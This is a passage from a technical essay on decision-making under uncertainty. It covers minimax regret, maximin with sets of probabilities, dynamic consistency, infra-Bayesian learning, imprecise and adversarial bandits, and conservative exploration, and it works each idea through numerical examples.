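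| Hold to the end | 19 | 1 | 4 | −16 | 16 |
| Sell early only after a fall | 19 | 1 | −7 | −7 | 11 |
| Sell early only after a rise | 5 | 5 | 4 | −16 | 16 |
| Sell after one period | 5 | 5 | −7 | −7 | 14 |
| Sell now | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19 |

The minimax regret investor plans to sell early only after a fall. If the price does fall, selling yields −7, while holding yields 4 or −16. Selling could therefore be 11 worse than holding, and holding could be 9 worse than selling, so the investor holds, contrary to the plan. Holding through two falls had a larger regret at the start because the investor then compared it with selling immediately, which is no longer possible.

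A maximin investor sells at once. But a maximin agent with a credal set can also abandon its plan. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) shows this with two urns of ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but the agent doesn't know how many of each are in which urn. A coin flip selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. A bet on black wins 3 or loses 1.

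However the marbles are divided, the probability of black is 1/2 and the bet is worth 1 on average, so the agent plans to accept it. Then the agent learns which urn the coin selected. Whichever urn it is, it might contain no black marbles, so the bet's lowest expected payoff is now −1 and the agent refuses. Statisticians call it *dilation* when evidence widens a range of probabilities whatever the evidence turns out to be.

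A minimax regret agent that can randomize has a milder form of the same problem. Before learning which urn it faces, it plans to bet for certain. Afterward, its regret would be 1 if it bet and lost, and 3 if it passed up a winning bet, so it bets with probability 3/4.

### Rectangular sets and backward induction

Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, identify the credal sets that prevent this problem for maximin. They call a set *rectangular* if the agent can take the probabilities of the next observation from one distribution in the set, take what follows each observation from others, and always get a distribution that is also in the set. If the next observation is X or Y, the set must contain

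m(X) p(· | X) + m(Y) p′(· | Y)

for any members m, p and p′. Epstein and Schneider assume that every observation has positive probability. They prove that an agent following maxmin expected utility at every point is dynamically consistent if and only if its set is rectangular and it updates each distribution by Bayes's rule.

In a rectangular set, the worst distribution for the next observation and the worst distribution for each continuation combine into a single member of the set. The worst case for the whole plan therefore agrees with the worst case for each part, and the agent can find its policy by *backward induction*, starting from the last decision:

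V(now) = max over actions of [ min over next-step distributions of the expected value of (payoff now + V(next)) ].

The set in the urn example isn't rectangular. One of its distributions puts all the black marbles in the first urn, and another puts them all in the second. Combining the all-white urn from each gives two all-white urns, which the agent knows is impossible. If the agent adds such combinations anyway, the bet's lowest expected payoff is −1 from the start, so it refuses the bet and never changes its mind. The agent becomes consistent by ignoring a fact about the marbles, and it gives up a bet with an expected payoff of 1 under every distribution in the original set.

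Whether a problem has a rectangular structure often depends on how long hidden causes last. *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Alvarez and Ferrando, 2026) uses backward induction to choose a sequence of medical treatments by maximin. The method allows for an unmeasured factor that affects both the treatment and the patient's next state, such as a brief flare of symptoms. It does not cover a lasting factor, such as chronic frailty, because such a factor links the uncertainty at one stage to the uncertainty at later stages.

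The quality of an unknown arm is a lasting factor of this kind. A designer could make the bandit rectangular by letting the arm's success probability be either 0.2 or 0.8 in each round, regardless of earlier rounds, but then the agent could learn nothing about future payoffs from past ones. Epstein and Schneider's framework also permits ranges that narrow as data arrive, but the designer must specify how they narrow.

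### Remembering forgone options

Rectangularity alone does not make a minimax regret agent consistent. The set of all distributions over the four price paths is rectangular, since it contains every combination of its members, but the investor changes plans because an option has disappeared. Hayashi proves that an agent that looks only at its remaining options can be fully consistent, both when information arrives and when options disappear, only if its choices don't depend on the menu. Minimax regret fails this condition because regret is measured against the best option on the menu.

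Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, consider an agent that still compares its options with opportunities it has forgone. If the investor still counts the chance to sell at the start, then the largest regret after a fall is 16 for holding and 11 for selling, so the investor sells, as planned. Halpern and Leung also use forgone opportunities to explain procrastination. A student plans to play today and study tomorrow, but by tomorrow the chance to study on both days and excel has gone. If the student no longer counts that chance, playing again can have the lower regret.

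Halpern and Leung prove that if the menu is fixed at the start, minimax expected regret satisfies their consistency axiom exactly when the set of distributions meets a version of rectangularity. Their theorem also has a technical condition on the shape of the set. The result holds because a fixed menu also fixes the best attainable payoff in each state, so the agent can minimize its largest expected regret by subtracting that amount from every payoff in the state and applying maximin to the results. Backward induction then works as before, except that the agent must remember the best payoff it could have earned from the start in each state.

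An agent that forgets this can still plan around its own future behavior. The investor foresees that they would hold after a fall, so the choice is between selling now and holding to the end. The investor holds, with a largest regret of 16. The plan to sell after a fall would have reduced that regret to 11, but the investor can't rely on following the plan.

In the two-arm bandit, it matters a great deal whether the agent sticks to its original policy. Suppose it instead recomputes its minimax regret policy before every round, taking the worst case over all states that are still possible. No run of failures rules out the good state, and the unknown arm's future payoffs in each state don't depend on past ones, so the agent ignores its data. In the last round it flips a coin, even if the unknown arm has just failed fifty times in a row. Keeping the original comparator doesn't solve this, because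 the agent still ignores how likely the failures were in each state.

Halpern and Leung (2012), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, offer a remedy that gives each distribution a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies its expected regret by that weight. After an observation, the agent multiplies each weight by the probability that distribution gave the observation, then rescales the weights so that the largest is 1. In the bandit, if both states start with a weight of 1 and the unknown arm has failed three more times than it has succeeded, the good state's weight falls to 1/64. In the last round, the agent then tries the arm with probability 1/65 instead of 1/2.

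If the process generating the data is stable, the weights concentrate on the distributions closest to the truth, and the agent comes to act like a Bayesian. But the weights alone don't guarantee consistency. Halpern and Leung's later theorem requires a form of rectangularity for weighted sets too.

### Paying to avoid free evidence

An agent may pay to avoid an observation that it expects would make it abandon its plan. In the urn example, the maximin agent expects to earn 1 if it bets without learning which urn the coin selected. If it learns this first, it will refuse the bet and get 0, so it would pay any amount below 1 to remain ignorant. The minimax regret agent would pay up to 0.25, because learning would lead it to refuse the bet a quarter of the time. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld gave a similar example in 2008.

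The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a Bayesian would never do this under standard assumptions. After learning, a Bayesian can choose the best act for each possible result, and the average payoff is at least as high as that of any single act chosen beforehand. In *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, Wheeler quotes Savage's earlier version of the argument, that "the person is free to ignore the observation." The maximin agent lacks this freedom because it knows it will respond to the observation once it has it.

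If the agent could commit in advance to betting, learning the urn would not hurt it. In *When Ignorance is Bliss*, Grünwald and Halpern defend such a commitment for one class of problems. In their example, a doctor knows how common two diseases are and learns a patient's address, but knows nothing about how addresses relate to the diseases. Grünwald and Halpern prove that ignoring the address and choosing the best treatment for the overall disease rates gives the lowest worst-case expected loss. This policy may no longer be best if the doctor knows something about the relationship.

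In *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, Hanany and Klibanoff instead change how the agent updates. Their agent applies Bayes's rule to only some of its distributions, and the ones it keeps depend on the plan it chose and the options it had. In the urn example, an agent that planned to bet could keep only the distributions that give black a probability of at least 1/4 in the selected urn. The bet's expected payoff would then never be negative, and the agent would go through with it. Two agents with the same evidence and initial set could end up with different beliefs because they had made different plans.

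Bradley and Steele keep ordinary updating and replace maximin with a more permissive rule, which forbids an option only if every distribution in the set favors the same alternative. After learning the urn, the agent may then either bet or refuse. Good's theorem applies to each distribution separately, and the rule always permits the act that a distribution favors after learning. Bradley and Steele use this to prove that the agent may always accept free evidence. The rule sometimes also permits paying to avoid it. They think no plausible rule for sets of probabilities can do better. The designer of an artificial agent would still have to add a way to choose among the permitted options, and choosing by the worst case would bring back the original problem.

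Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, points out that Good's argument assumes the agent is certain it will update by Bayes's rule. If the agent is unsure of this, maximizing expected utility can require it to refuse free and relevant information, even when it has a single probability distribution.

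## Learning when success is measured against the maximin value

A designer can use regret for some of what the agent doesn't know and maximin for the rest. Some facts about an environment stay the same, so the agent can learn them, and it is fair to compare the agent with one that knew them from the start. Other things may keep changing in ways that no amount of data would predict, and for those the agent can settle for the best worst-case guarantee. *Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of learning that Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, combines the two criteria along these lines.

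### Maximin inside regret

A hypothesis in this theory is a *law*, which specifies a credal set for each action in each situation. An adversary, usually called Murphy, picks the distribution of the next observation from that set. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, an introductory essay, gives the example of a law under which a hot stove always burns the hand, while anything may happen elsewhere. Murphy knows the agent's policy and minimizes its total payoff, so he may be generous for a while to mislead the agent.

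The value of a policy π under a law Λ is its worst case:

V(π, Λ) = min over environments that Λ allows of the expected total payoff of π.

The regret of π under Λ is the gap between this and the best worst case that any policy achieves under the same law:

Regret(π, Λ) = [ max over π′ of V(π′, Λ) ] − V(π, Λ).

A class of laws is *learnable* if there are policies, one for each horizon, whose regret per round goes to zero under every law in the class as the horizon grows. If every law allows exactly one environment, this regret is ordinary regret. If the class contains only one law, the agent is a plain maximin agent.

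In the two-arm bandit, the agent's behavior depends on how the designer divides the uncertainty. The table shows three ways to divide it when the bandit runs for 100 rounds and the safe arm gives a reward of 0.5.

| Laws for the unknown arm's average payoff | Best guarantee under each law | Regret of always playing safe |
|---|---|---|
| One law: anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8 in each round | 50 | 0 |
| Two laws: always 0.2, or always 0.8 | 50, 80 | 0, 30 |
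| Two laws: anywhere from 0.1 to 0.4, or anywhere from 0.6 to 0.9 | 50, 60 | 0, 10 |

With a single law, the agent never explores. With two laws, it has to find out which one holds, because the safe arm has a large regret under the more favorable law. In the last row, however, the agent only needs to earn about 60 under the favorable law, even if the arm happens to pay 0.9 throughout. An agent with a prior over laws can minimize its prior-weighted average regret instead of keeping regret low under every law.

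### Learning part of an environment

Laws are meant for environments that the agent cannot model completely. Standard learning theory bounds an agent's regret only if the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, and the real world is too complex to be one of them.

In the essay's example, all of an agent's hypotheses are ordinary bandits, in which each observation depends only on the current action. The agent plays a bad action as long as its observations alternate perfectly between 0 and 1, and switches permanently to a good action once the pattern breaks. Under every bandit hypothesis the pattern soon breaks, so this policy has very low regret. But if the true environment does alternate, the agent plays the bad action forever. Adding hypotheses with a finite number of hidden states removes this failure, but the agent could still fail in the same way on a sequence that has a 1 at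 every square-free position (a number not divisible by any perfect square greater than 1) and a 0 elsewhere.

A law can cover this case without describing the whole sequence. Under one such law, every position divisible by 4 or 9 has a 0, and Murphy is free to choose the rest. The agent loses 1 for each 1 in the sequence, and another 0.1 each time it plays the bad action. An agent that always plays the good action loses at most 2/3 per round on average, because Murphy can put a 1 in only two thirds of the positions. If the agent instead plays the bad action whenever its history matches the square-free sequence, Murphy can produce that sequence, which has a 1 in about 61 percent of positions, and the agent loses about 0.71 per round. Its regret under the law is about 0.04 per round, however long it plays, so a policy with low regret under this law can't have this flaw.

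### Why infra-bandits are learnable

An *infra-bandit* is a law that assigns each arm a fixed credal set, regardless of what has happened before. The essay proves that any class of infra-bandits is learnable, using a simple policy. The agent plays the arm with the highest average payoff so far, and occasionally tries every arm, at a rate that falls toward zero without ever reaching it. The argument goes as follows:

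1. Let v be the highest payoff per round that the true law lets an agent guarantee, and let a* be an arm that guarantees it. Each time the agent plays a*, the expected payoff is at least v, whatever Murphy does. Since the agent never stops trying a*, its observed average eventually stays above v − ε, for any small ε.
2. From then on, except when exploring, the agent plays only arms whose average so far is at least v − ε.
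3. Take any arm, and consider the last round in which the agent picked it for its average. Up to that point the arm had paid at least v − ε per play. Afterward the agent played it only to explore, which takes up a shrinking share of the rounds.
4. Adding up the arms, the agent earns at least about v − ε per round. This is true under every law in the class, and the agent never needs to know which one holds.

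Murphy gains little by bluffing. Suppose the unknown arm yields 0.9 per round for fifty rounds to attract the agent and then drops to 0.3. If we ignore exploration, the agent stays for another hundred rounds, until the arm's average falls to the safe arm's 0.5. By then it has received 45 + 30 = 75, exactly what the safe arm would have yielded over the same 150 rounds.

The essay also reports a broader theorem of Kosoy's, that laws with finitely many hidden states are learnable if the agent can always get from any state to any other, whatever Murphy does. This condition excludes traps, which a later section discusses.

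### A lower standard than external regret

Suppose that in each round Murphy can set the unknown arm's average reward anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9, while the safe arm gives a reward of 0.5. The unknown arm's worst-case average is 0.3, so always playing the safe arm is optimal and has no regret under this law. If the unknown arm averages 0.9 in all 100 rounds, the same policy has an external regret of 40. Like the maximin agent described earlier, an agent whose only hypothesis is this law never tries the unknown arm.

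Several laws can be true at once, and another true law can require the agent to earn more. If the arm always pays 0.9, then a law that keeps its average between 0.8 and 0.9 is also true, and that law allows a guarantee of 80. An agent that has low regret under this law too must earn nearly 80. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) states the general result that an agent with low regret under every law in its class earns at least about as much as the highest guarantee among the true laws. How much the agent must take advantage of a favorable environment therefore depends on how finely the designer's laws describe that environment.

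Low external regret implies low regret against the maximin value v, because the best fixed arm in hindsight earns at least as much as the maximin arm a*, which earns at least v per round on average. EXP3 has low external regret, so it learns every infra-bandit with a finite number of arms.

The weaker standard is useful where low external regret can't be guaranteed. With infinitely many arms, EXP3's bound gives no guarantee unless similar arms have similar payoffs. For tasks with many steps, Appel and Kosoy cite an earlier theorem showing that regret against the best policy in hindsight can grow exponentially with the number of steps, a problem that regret against the maximin value avoids. External regret is also hard to interpret here, because Murphy chooses only the outcomes that actually occur, so it isn't clear what payoff another arm would have given. The same difficulty arises for external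 regret against adaptive opponents.

### Imprecise bandits

Kosoy (2025) works out this approach in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* for bandits that may have infinitely many arms. One example is a city that sets the durations of its traffic lights every day. Residents of one neighborhood drive to the beach or the cinema. The expected total of these trips is an unknown constant, but the split between the two destinations may depend on the weather, the films showing or the lights themselves. Expected traffic on a crossing road is another unknown constant. The city can learn the two constants without learning the split, and look for the light settings that give the shortest total waiting time under the worst possible split.

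An ordinary bandit model doesn't fit, because the payoff of a given setting changes from day to day. Methods for adversarial bandits don't fit either, because there are infinitely many settings, and drivers might change their behavior abruptly once a light's duration passes some threshold.

Kosoy's main theorem needs four assumptions:

- Each law restricts only the expected value of the outcome.
- The restrictions are linear equations, not inequalities.
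- The reward is a convex function of the outcome and never changes faster than the outcome does.
- A fixed number of parameters describes each law, and the equations are linear in those parameters.

Requiring equations excludes many natural laws. If the agent observes only its reward, a single linear equation either fixes the average reward exactly or leaves it unconstrained, so it cannot express the range from 0.3 to 0.9. Kosoy mentions that simple examples with inequalities on the expected reward often have poor regret bounds. The agent does better if it also observes something else, such as the traffic on each road.

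Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB, keeps a set of laws that fit the data so far. It picks the law with the highest maximin value and plays the arm that is best in the worst case under that law. It keeps playing this arm until it has enough observations to shrink the set substantially, then discards the laws that no longer fit and picks again. The agent is thus optimistic about which law is true and pessimistic about what Murphy will do under it. If the average outcome fits the chosen law, the agent has received at least roughly what that law guarantees, which is no less than what the true law guarantees. If the outcome doesn't fit, the agent can rule out the chosen law.

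After T rounds, the regret is at most on the order of

(R / S) × D² × W^(5/6) × √T,

apart from logarithms and a term that hardly grows with T. Here D is the dimension of the space of laws and W is the number of equations. R depends on how the parameters are scaled. S lies between 0 and 1 and is small if the equations meet the boundary of the possible outcomes at a shallow angle. Kosoy's earlier thesis gives examples showing that the bound must depend on both R and S.

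These factors can be large. In another of Kosoy's examples, a doctor adjusts a patient's doses every month. Two symptoms follow known formulas with five unknown constants, and a third symptom is left to Murphy. Here D is 10, W is 5, S is 1 and R is at most 12. Even without the omitted constants and logarithms, the bound is about 4,600√T. If rewards are between 0 and 1, then until T reaches 21 million months, the bound is more than the doctor could lose. The theorem establishes how regret grows, but it doesn't guarantee that the doctor will learn anything useful in time.

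### Tasks with many steps

Appel and Kosoy drop the linear structure and let a law assign any convex set of distributions to each action. They imagine a household robot that can predict its own movements and the behavior of objects with ordinary probabilities, but can only narrow down what people will do. An action may also be a whole policy for a multi-step episode, so the theory covers reinforcement learning.

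The central quantity is a version of the *decision-estimation coefficient*. It measures how much regret the agent must risk under laws that it can't distinguish from the truth, to within some precision ε, using its current predictions. If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and the agent can estimate well enough, then some algorithm's regret grows as a power of T below 1. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power, no algorithm can achieve this. The coefficient is good for separating learnable classes from unlearnable ones but less precise about rates. For a coefficient that shrinks like √ε, the upper bound on regret grows as T^(3/4) and the lower bound as T^(1/2), ignoring the contribution from estimation.

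Estimation has a difficulty here that it doesn't have in ordinary bandits, because predictions can be consistent with a true law and still be too high. Suppose the law is that an arm pays at least 0.7, and the arm actually pays 0.8. An agent that keeps predicting 0.9 never contradicts the law, but in every round it receives 0.1 less than it predicted.

Appel and Kosoy solve this with an estimator modeled on a prediction market. Each law has a bettor that profits if the agent's predictions conflict with that law, and another bettor, the pessimist, profits if the predicted rewards are too high. The algorithm sets its predictions so that the bettors' total wealth cannot grow. This prevents any bettor from profiting steadily, so the agent's total overestimate is at most on the order of √T.

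For linear laws, this reduces the dependence on the dimension from D² to D. For episodes of H steps with S states and A actions, the regret after T episodes is on the order of H√(S³AT), up to logarithms. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). After adjusting for a difference in how the two results scale rewards, and ignoring constants, the new bound is smaller once T exceeds about S⁷A, which is 50 million episodes for ten states and five actions. Every episode starts afresh, so a mistake can do no harm beyond its own episode.

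The new algorithm is not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether an efficient one could achieve the √T rate. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) implement an agent of this type and report that it outperforms classical agents in the worst case.

### Logarithmic regret in games

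A lower standard can also allow faster learning. *Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback* (Ito, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that repeatedly plays a zero-sum game without knowing the payoffs. The paper measures the agent's shortfall from the *pure-strategy maximin value*, the highest payoff per round it could guarantee with a single fixed action if it knew the game. This shortfall never exceeds the external regret, which in general must grow as √T even in simple games.

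Take this game, in which the table shows the agent's average payoffs:

| | Murphy plays low | Murphy plays high |
|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Arm 2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Arm 1 guarantees 0.5 and forms a *strict equilibrium* with "low", meaning that either player would do worse by switching alone. Ito and colleagues prove that in any game with a strict equilibrium, the Tsallis-INF algorithm described earlier has a shortfall on the order of log T against any opponent.

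This is because Murphy must sometimes play "high" to make arm 2 look attractive, and whenever he does so while the agent is on arm 1, the agent receives 0.2 more than its guarantee. These extra rewards eventually outweigh the agent's losses from its mistakes. The bound is proportional to log T divided by the product of two gaps, both 0.2 here, and Ito and colleagues show that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable. They did not try to find good constants, and with those in their proof, the logarithmic bound improves on the ordinary √T bound in this game only after about 400 million rounds.

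If arm 1 gave exactly 0.5 whatever Murphy did, the equilibrium would no longer be strict. Murphy could disguise arm 2 without losing anything, and the logarithmic guarantee would disappear. Ito and colleagues show that a loss of about √T is then unavoidable, using a game in which one arm always gives 0 on average and the other gives 0 or −1. Murphy chooses −1 with probability 1/√T, which is too rarely for the agent to identify the worse arm from noisy payoffs but often enough to lower its total payoff by about √T. A perfectly safe arm therefore makes this kind of learning harder for an agent that doesn't know in advance what the arms guarantee.

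In games with no pure-strategy equilibrium, the shortfall against the pure-strategy maximin value stays below a constant. An agent that randomizes can guarantee more per round than any fixed action does, so its lead over that value grows in proportion to T, while its external regret grows only as √T. But the pure-strategy maximin value can be very low in such games. In matching pennies, where the agent wins 1 if two coins match and loses 1 otherwise, an opponent who anticipates a fixed choice always wins. The value is therefore −1, the lowest possible payoff, so every policy achieves at least that much.

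The agent can do better if it sees what Murphy played. Ito and colleagues' second algorithm, Maximin-UCB, keeps an optimistic estimate for every cell of the payoff table and plays the arm with the highest minimum estimate. Like IUCB, it assumes favorable values for the unknown payoffs and the worst move from the opponent. Its shortfall is on the order of log T in every game, including those with a perfectly safe arm. Appel and Kosoy consider this feedback unnatural for their purposes. Their Murphy stands for whatever the agent cannot model, so there is usually no move to observe.

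### An argument for maximin from learnability

An agent can judge a policy under a given law by scoring the set of outcome distributions that the policy could produce. Maximin scores the set by its lowest expected payoff, but an agent could use another rule, such as *maximax*, which uses the highest. Kosoy has asked which of these other rules would leave natural classes of laws learnable.

Maximin passes this test, at least for laws with finitely many states in which the agent can always get from any state to any other. So does any weighted average of maximin and maximax. Many other rules fail, including some that add the worst case for one payoff to the worst case for another.

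An example shows how such a sum can fail. Action a yields either one unit of health or one unit of money, as Murphy chooses, while action b yields 0.3 of each. The worst case under a is 0 for health and 0 for money, so a scores 0 and b scores 0.6. Under a second law a always yields health, and under a third it always yields money, so a scores 1 under both. If a has yielded only health so far, the agent can't tell whether Murphy is choosing. To have low regret under the health law it must keep playing a, and the money law requires the same after a run of money. But under the law that lets Murphy choose, this policy could end up with almost no money or with almost no health. Its score is then close to 0, compared with 0.6 for always playing b, so no policy has low regret under all three laws.

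Maximin avoids this conflict because it applies a single payoff to each environment. When Murphy imitates a more favorable law, an agent that earns what that law guarantees also earns at least what the true law guarantees.

Mixtures of maximin and maximax reduce to maximin on a modified credal set. Suppose the mixed rule puts weight t on the worst case, and let P be the distribution in the credal set that is best for the action the rule picks. The modified set replaces each distribution Q with the blend tQ + (1 − t)P. Maximin on this set can pick the same action, and any action it picks is also optimal under the mixed rule.

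Rules that never score a larger set lower also seem to be learnable, but Kosoy finds them uninteresting because they amount to assuming that Murphy is helpful. Kosoy left open whether any other rules are learnable. If none are, learnability would justify maximin in a new way, different from axioms such as Milnor's. But it would not count against minimax regret, because the rules Kosoy compares score a policy by its own possible outcomes, while regret also depends on what other policies would have earned in the same environment.

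### Unexplained good luck

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* raises an objection to the whole approach. Suppose an agent has learned that the stove burns and attributes everything else to Murphy, so it expects misfortunes such as rain and a stubbed toe. Then the rain stops and it finds a coin in its pocket. These are worth more to the agent than avoiding a burn, so Murphy can't have arranged them merely to trick it into touching the stove. The agent has no plan for such luck, and nothing in the theory stops it from responding by touching the stove.

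Suppose a burn lowers the reward by 0.1 per round and all other events together add between 0 and 1, as Murphy chooses. An agent that never touches the stove is guaranteed 0. An agent that touches it only when other events add at least 0.5 is also guaranteed 0, because Murphy would have to let the agent gain at least 0.5 to inflict a loss of 0.1. Both policies therefore have zero regret. This is the same defect in the theory that allowed a maximin agent to turn down a second dollar after an unexpected first one.

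A law that approximately describes the luck would rule out the foolish policy. If other events must pay at least 0.45 in every round, an agent that stays away from the stove is guaranteed 0.45, while the celebrating agent could end up with 0.4. The designer might therefore include many laws that limit how bad unexplained events can be on average. According to the essay, this would probably not be enough, because each law must set a period for the average, and an environment with longer and longer runs of good and bad luck would eventually violate the law whatever the period. A law about the agent's whole lifetime would depend on the horizon, and the agent might have to spend much of its life testing it.

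Kosoy replied that the agent might touch the stove only because it is exploring, to test hypotheses in which touching it is sometimes good. The essay's author answered that exploration explains an occasional burn, but that this agent has already seen the stove burn its hand many times. The author still found it strange that a change in the weather would remove the guarantee that the agent will stay away.

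Kosoy then accepted that low regret alone doesn't rule out touching the stove, but argued that a natural algorithm wouldn't do it without a reason. An algorithm like IUCB follows the best policy for some plausible law, so it touches the stove only if a plausible law makes that worthwhile. This assumes the policy it follows is sensible after good news. Kosoy tried to guarantee this by requiring the agent to converge to a policy that remains optimal when the law includes a little noise, but then withdrew the proposal because two laws can both be true even though no single policy is optimal for both.

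Kosoy tentatively concludes that the agent may have to touch the stove now and then. A rich enough class always contains some law under which touching the stove has a hidden benefit, and an agent that never checks would have high regret under that law.

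## Keeping a guaranteed minimum while exploring

If an agent has to try risky actions now and then, its designer can decide in advance how much it may lose by exploring. In the two-arm bandit, giving up 1.5 of the guaranteed 50 units was enough for the agent to learn well, but the unknown arm's average payoff was known to be either 0.2 or 0.8. If the average could be anything, allowing a small loss helps much less.

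### The price of favoring one arm

Suppose the designer favors one arm, such as the safe one, and requires the agent's expected total reward to be at most B below what that arm would have yielded. Lattimore (2015), in *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits*, proves that the agent's worst-case regret against some other arm must then be at least on the order of TK/B. With two arms, the product of the two regrets therefore can't be much smaller than T.

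A rough argument shows why keeping the guarantee increases regret. If the unknown arm is worse than the safe one by ε, each trial loses ε, so the agent can make at most B/ε trials without losing more than B. It needs about 1/ε² trials to tell this arm from one that is better by ε. When ε is 1/B, both numbers equal B², and for any smaller gap the agent can't make enough trials. It therefore can't rule out that an arm better by about 1/B is actually worse, so it stays on the safe arm and misses about T/B in reward. The table shows the results for two arms and T = 10,000, ignoring constants.

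| Permitted loss B | Smallest gap the agent can detect | Trials it can afford at that gap | Regret if the unknown arm is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 |

With B = 1 the agent can try the other arm only about once, and it learns almost nothing from one noisy payoff. It therefore has to stay on the safe arm even if the other is much better, which is nearly what a strict maximin agent does with B = 0. The constants in Lattimore's proof make the forced regrets around ten times smaller, but dividing the permitted loss by ten still multiplies the regret by ten.

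The last row is more encouraging. If the safe arm yields 0.5 per round, it guarantees 5,000 over these rounds, so a permitted loss of 100 is 2 percent of the guarantee. Over a million rounds, the balanced choice is B = 1,000, or 0.2 percent. To learn well, the agent has to permit a loss on the order of √T, which becomes a negligible share of the total as the horizon grows.

Lattimore's frontier applies to an agent that can't rule out very small gaps. It doesn't limit the agent in the two-state example, where the gap is always 0.3 and about a dozen trials are enough to detect it, whatever the horizon.

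With more arms, the same B requires accepting more regret against some other arm. With ten arms, 10,000 rounds and B = 100, that regret is on the order of 1,000, compared with about 300 for an algorithm that treats all the arms alike. Lattimore gives an algorithm that achieves every point on the frontier up to a constant. It scores each arm by adding a bonus for uncertainty to the arm's average payoff so far and subtracting B_i/T, then plays the arm with the highest score. Here B_i is the regret the designer accepts against arm i. If the designer accepts 10 for the safe arm and 1,000 for the unknown one over 10,000 rounds, the algorithm subtracts about 0.1 more from the unknown arm's score than from the safe arm's. In simulations with two arms, the algorithm with this subtraction did better than the original when the favored arm was the better one and much worse otherwise. The proven constant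 is 252, which makes the upper bound too loose to be informative at such short horizons.

The lower bound also holds if an adversary sets the payoffs. EXP3 comes within a logarithmic factor of this bound if the favored arm starts with a larger weight, though Lattimore did not know whether that factor is necessary. *Causal Bandits* (2024) finds a similar trade-off for an agent that wants low regret R₁ in benign environments and accepts higher regret R₂ in general. An algorithm can achieve both, up to logarithmic factors, if R₁R₂ is at least the number of actions times T.

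### When the agent sees every payoff

Lattimore calls the results "elegant, but disappointing", because an agent that sees every arm's reward in each round can keep its regret against one arm very low with little extra regret against the others. The designer can give each arm a prior weight ρ, and the regret against that arm is then on the order of √(T ln(1/ρ)). With two arms and T = 10,000, a weight of 1 − 1/T on the favored arm keeps the regret against it at about 1 and the regret against the other arm at about 300. In a bandit, where the agent sees only the chosen arm's reward, protecting the favored arm this well would raise the regret against the other arm into the thousands.

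The agent can stay on the favored arm until the record shows that another is clearly ahead, because it keeps seeing the other arms' payoffs while it waits. For example, an investor who holds an index fund can still see the returns of every other asset. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) gives an algorithm for such problems whose regret against a chosen baseline is on the order of log² T. Its regret against the best fixed choice is close to √T in general, and much lower if payoffs have fixed averages with clear gaps. The paper describes the baseline regret as near-constant, but for T = 10,000, log² T is about 85 and √T is 100, so the advantage becomes large only at longer horizons.

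### Saving up for exploration

A company may be able to tolerate a loss that grows with its revenue. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine one that wants to try new content on its website but can never afford to fall more than 10 percent behind what its current design would have earned. If the safe arm pays μ₀ on average, the constraint is

expected payoff of the arms played in rounds 1 to t ≥ (1 − α)μ₀t, for every round t,

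where α is the share the company is willing to lose. The difference between the two sides is the agent's *budget*. Every round on the safe arm adds αμ₀ to it, and every round on an arm with average payoff μ changes it by μ − (1 − α)μ₀. The agent can explore as long as the budget stays at or above zero. (This bookkeeping assumes that a bad trial costs a limited amount once. A later section considers mistakes that the agent can't undo.)

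In the two-arm bandit with α = 0.1, each safe round adds 0.05 to the budget, and each trial in the bad state uses up 0.45 − 0.2 = 0.25, so the agent has to play the safe arm five times for every trial. If it follows the earlier policy of making seven trials and keeping the unknown arm after four or more successes, it finishes its trials in round 42 instead of round 7. Its regret in the good state rises from 0.9 to about 11, almost all of it from the 35 safe rounds. In the bad state its regret is about 2.7.

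The agent has to wait because the constraint must hold in every round. If the company needed 90 percent of the safe total only at the end, the agent could make all seven trials right away, since that policy guarantees 47 and the constraint requires 45.

An agent that doesn't know the possible success rates has to estimate its budget. Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, does this in every round:

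1. For each unknown arm, compute an interval that very probably contains its average payoff.
2. Pick the arm with the highest upper end. The safe arm's interval is just μ₀.
3. Add up the lower ends for all the arms played so far and for the arm just picked, and subtract (1 − α)μ₀t.
4. If the result is at least zero, play the picked arm. Otherwise play the safe arm.

The agent thus uses optimistic estimates to choose which arm to try and pessimistic ones to check that trying it won't break the guarantee. With μ₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, it assumes at first that the unknown arm might give no reward, so it plays nine safe rounds before its first trial. If the arm does well, the lower end of its estimated range rises. Once that passes 0.45, playing the arm adds to the estimated budget, and the agent no longer needs to play safe rounds first.

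With high probability, the algorithm satisfies the constraint in every round and its regret is on the order of

√(KTL) + KL/(αμ₀),

where K is the number of unknown arms and L grows logarithmically with T. The first term is the ordinary cost of exploring and the second is the cost of caution. For one unknown arm and a million rounds, with the simplest intervals that Wu and colleagues propose, the two terms are about 10,500 and 2,200, ignoring constants. Over 10,000 rounds they are about 860 and 1,500, so caution costs more than exploration itself.

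A simpler approach is to play the safe arm until the margin covers the worst regret that an ordinary algorithm could incur, and then run that algorithm without restrictions. This multiplies the regret by about 1/(αμ₀), or 20 in the example. Conservative UCB avoids most of this increase because it starts learning before the margin covers the worst case, and what it learns can make a larger margin unnecessary.

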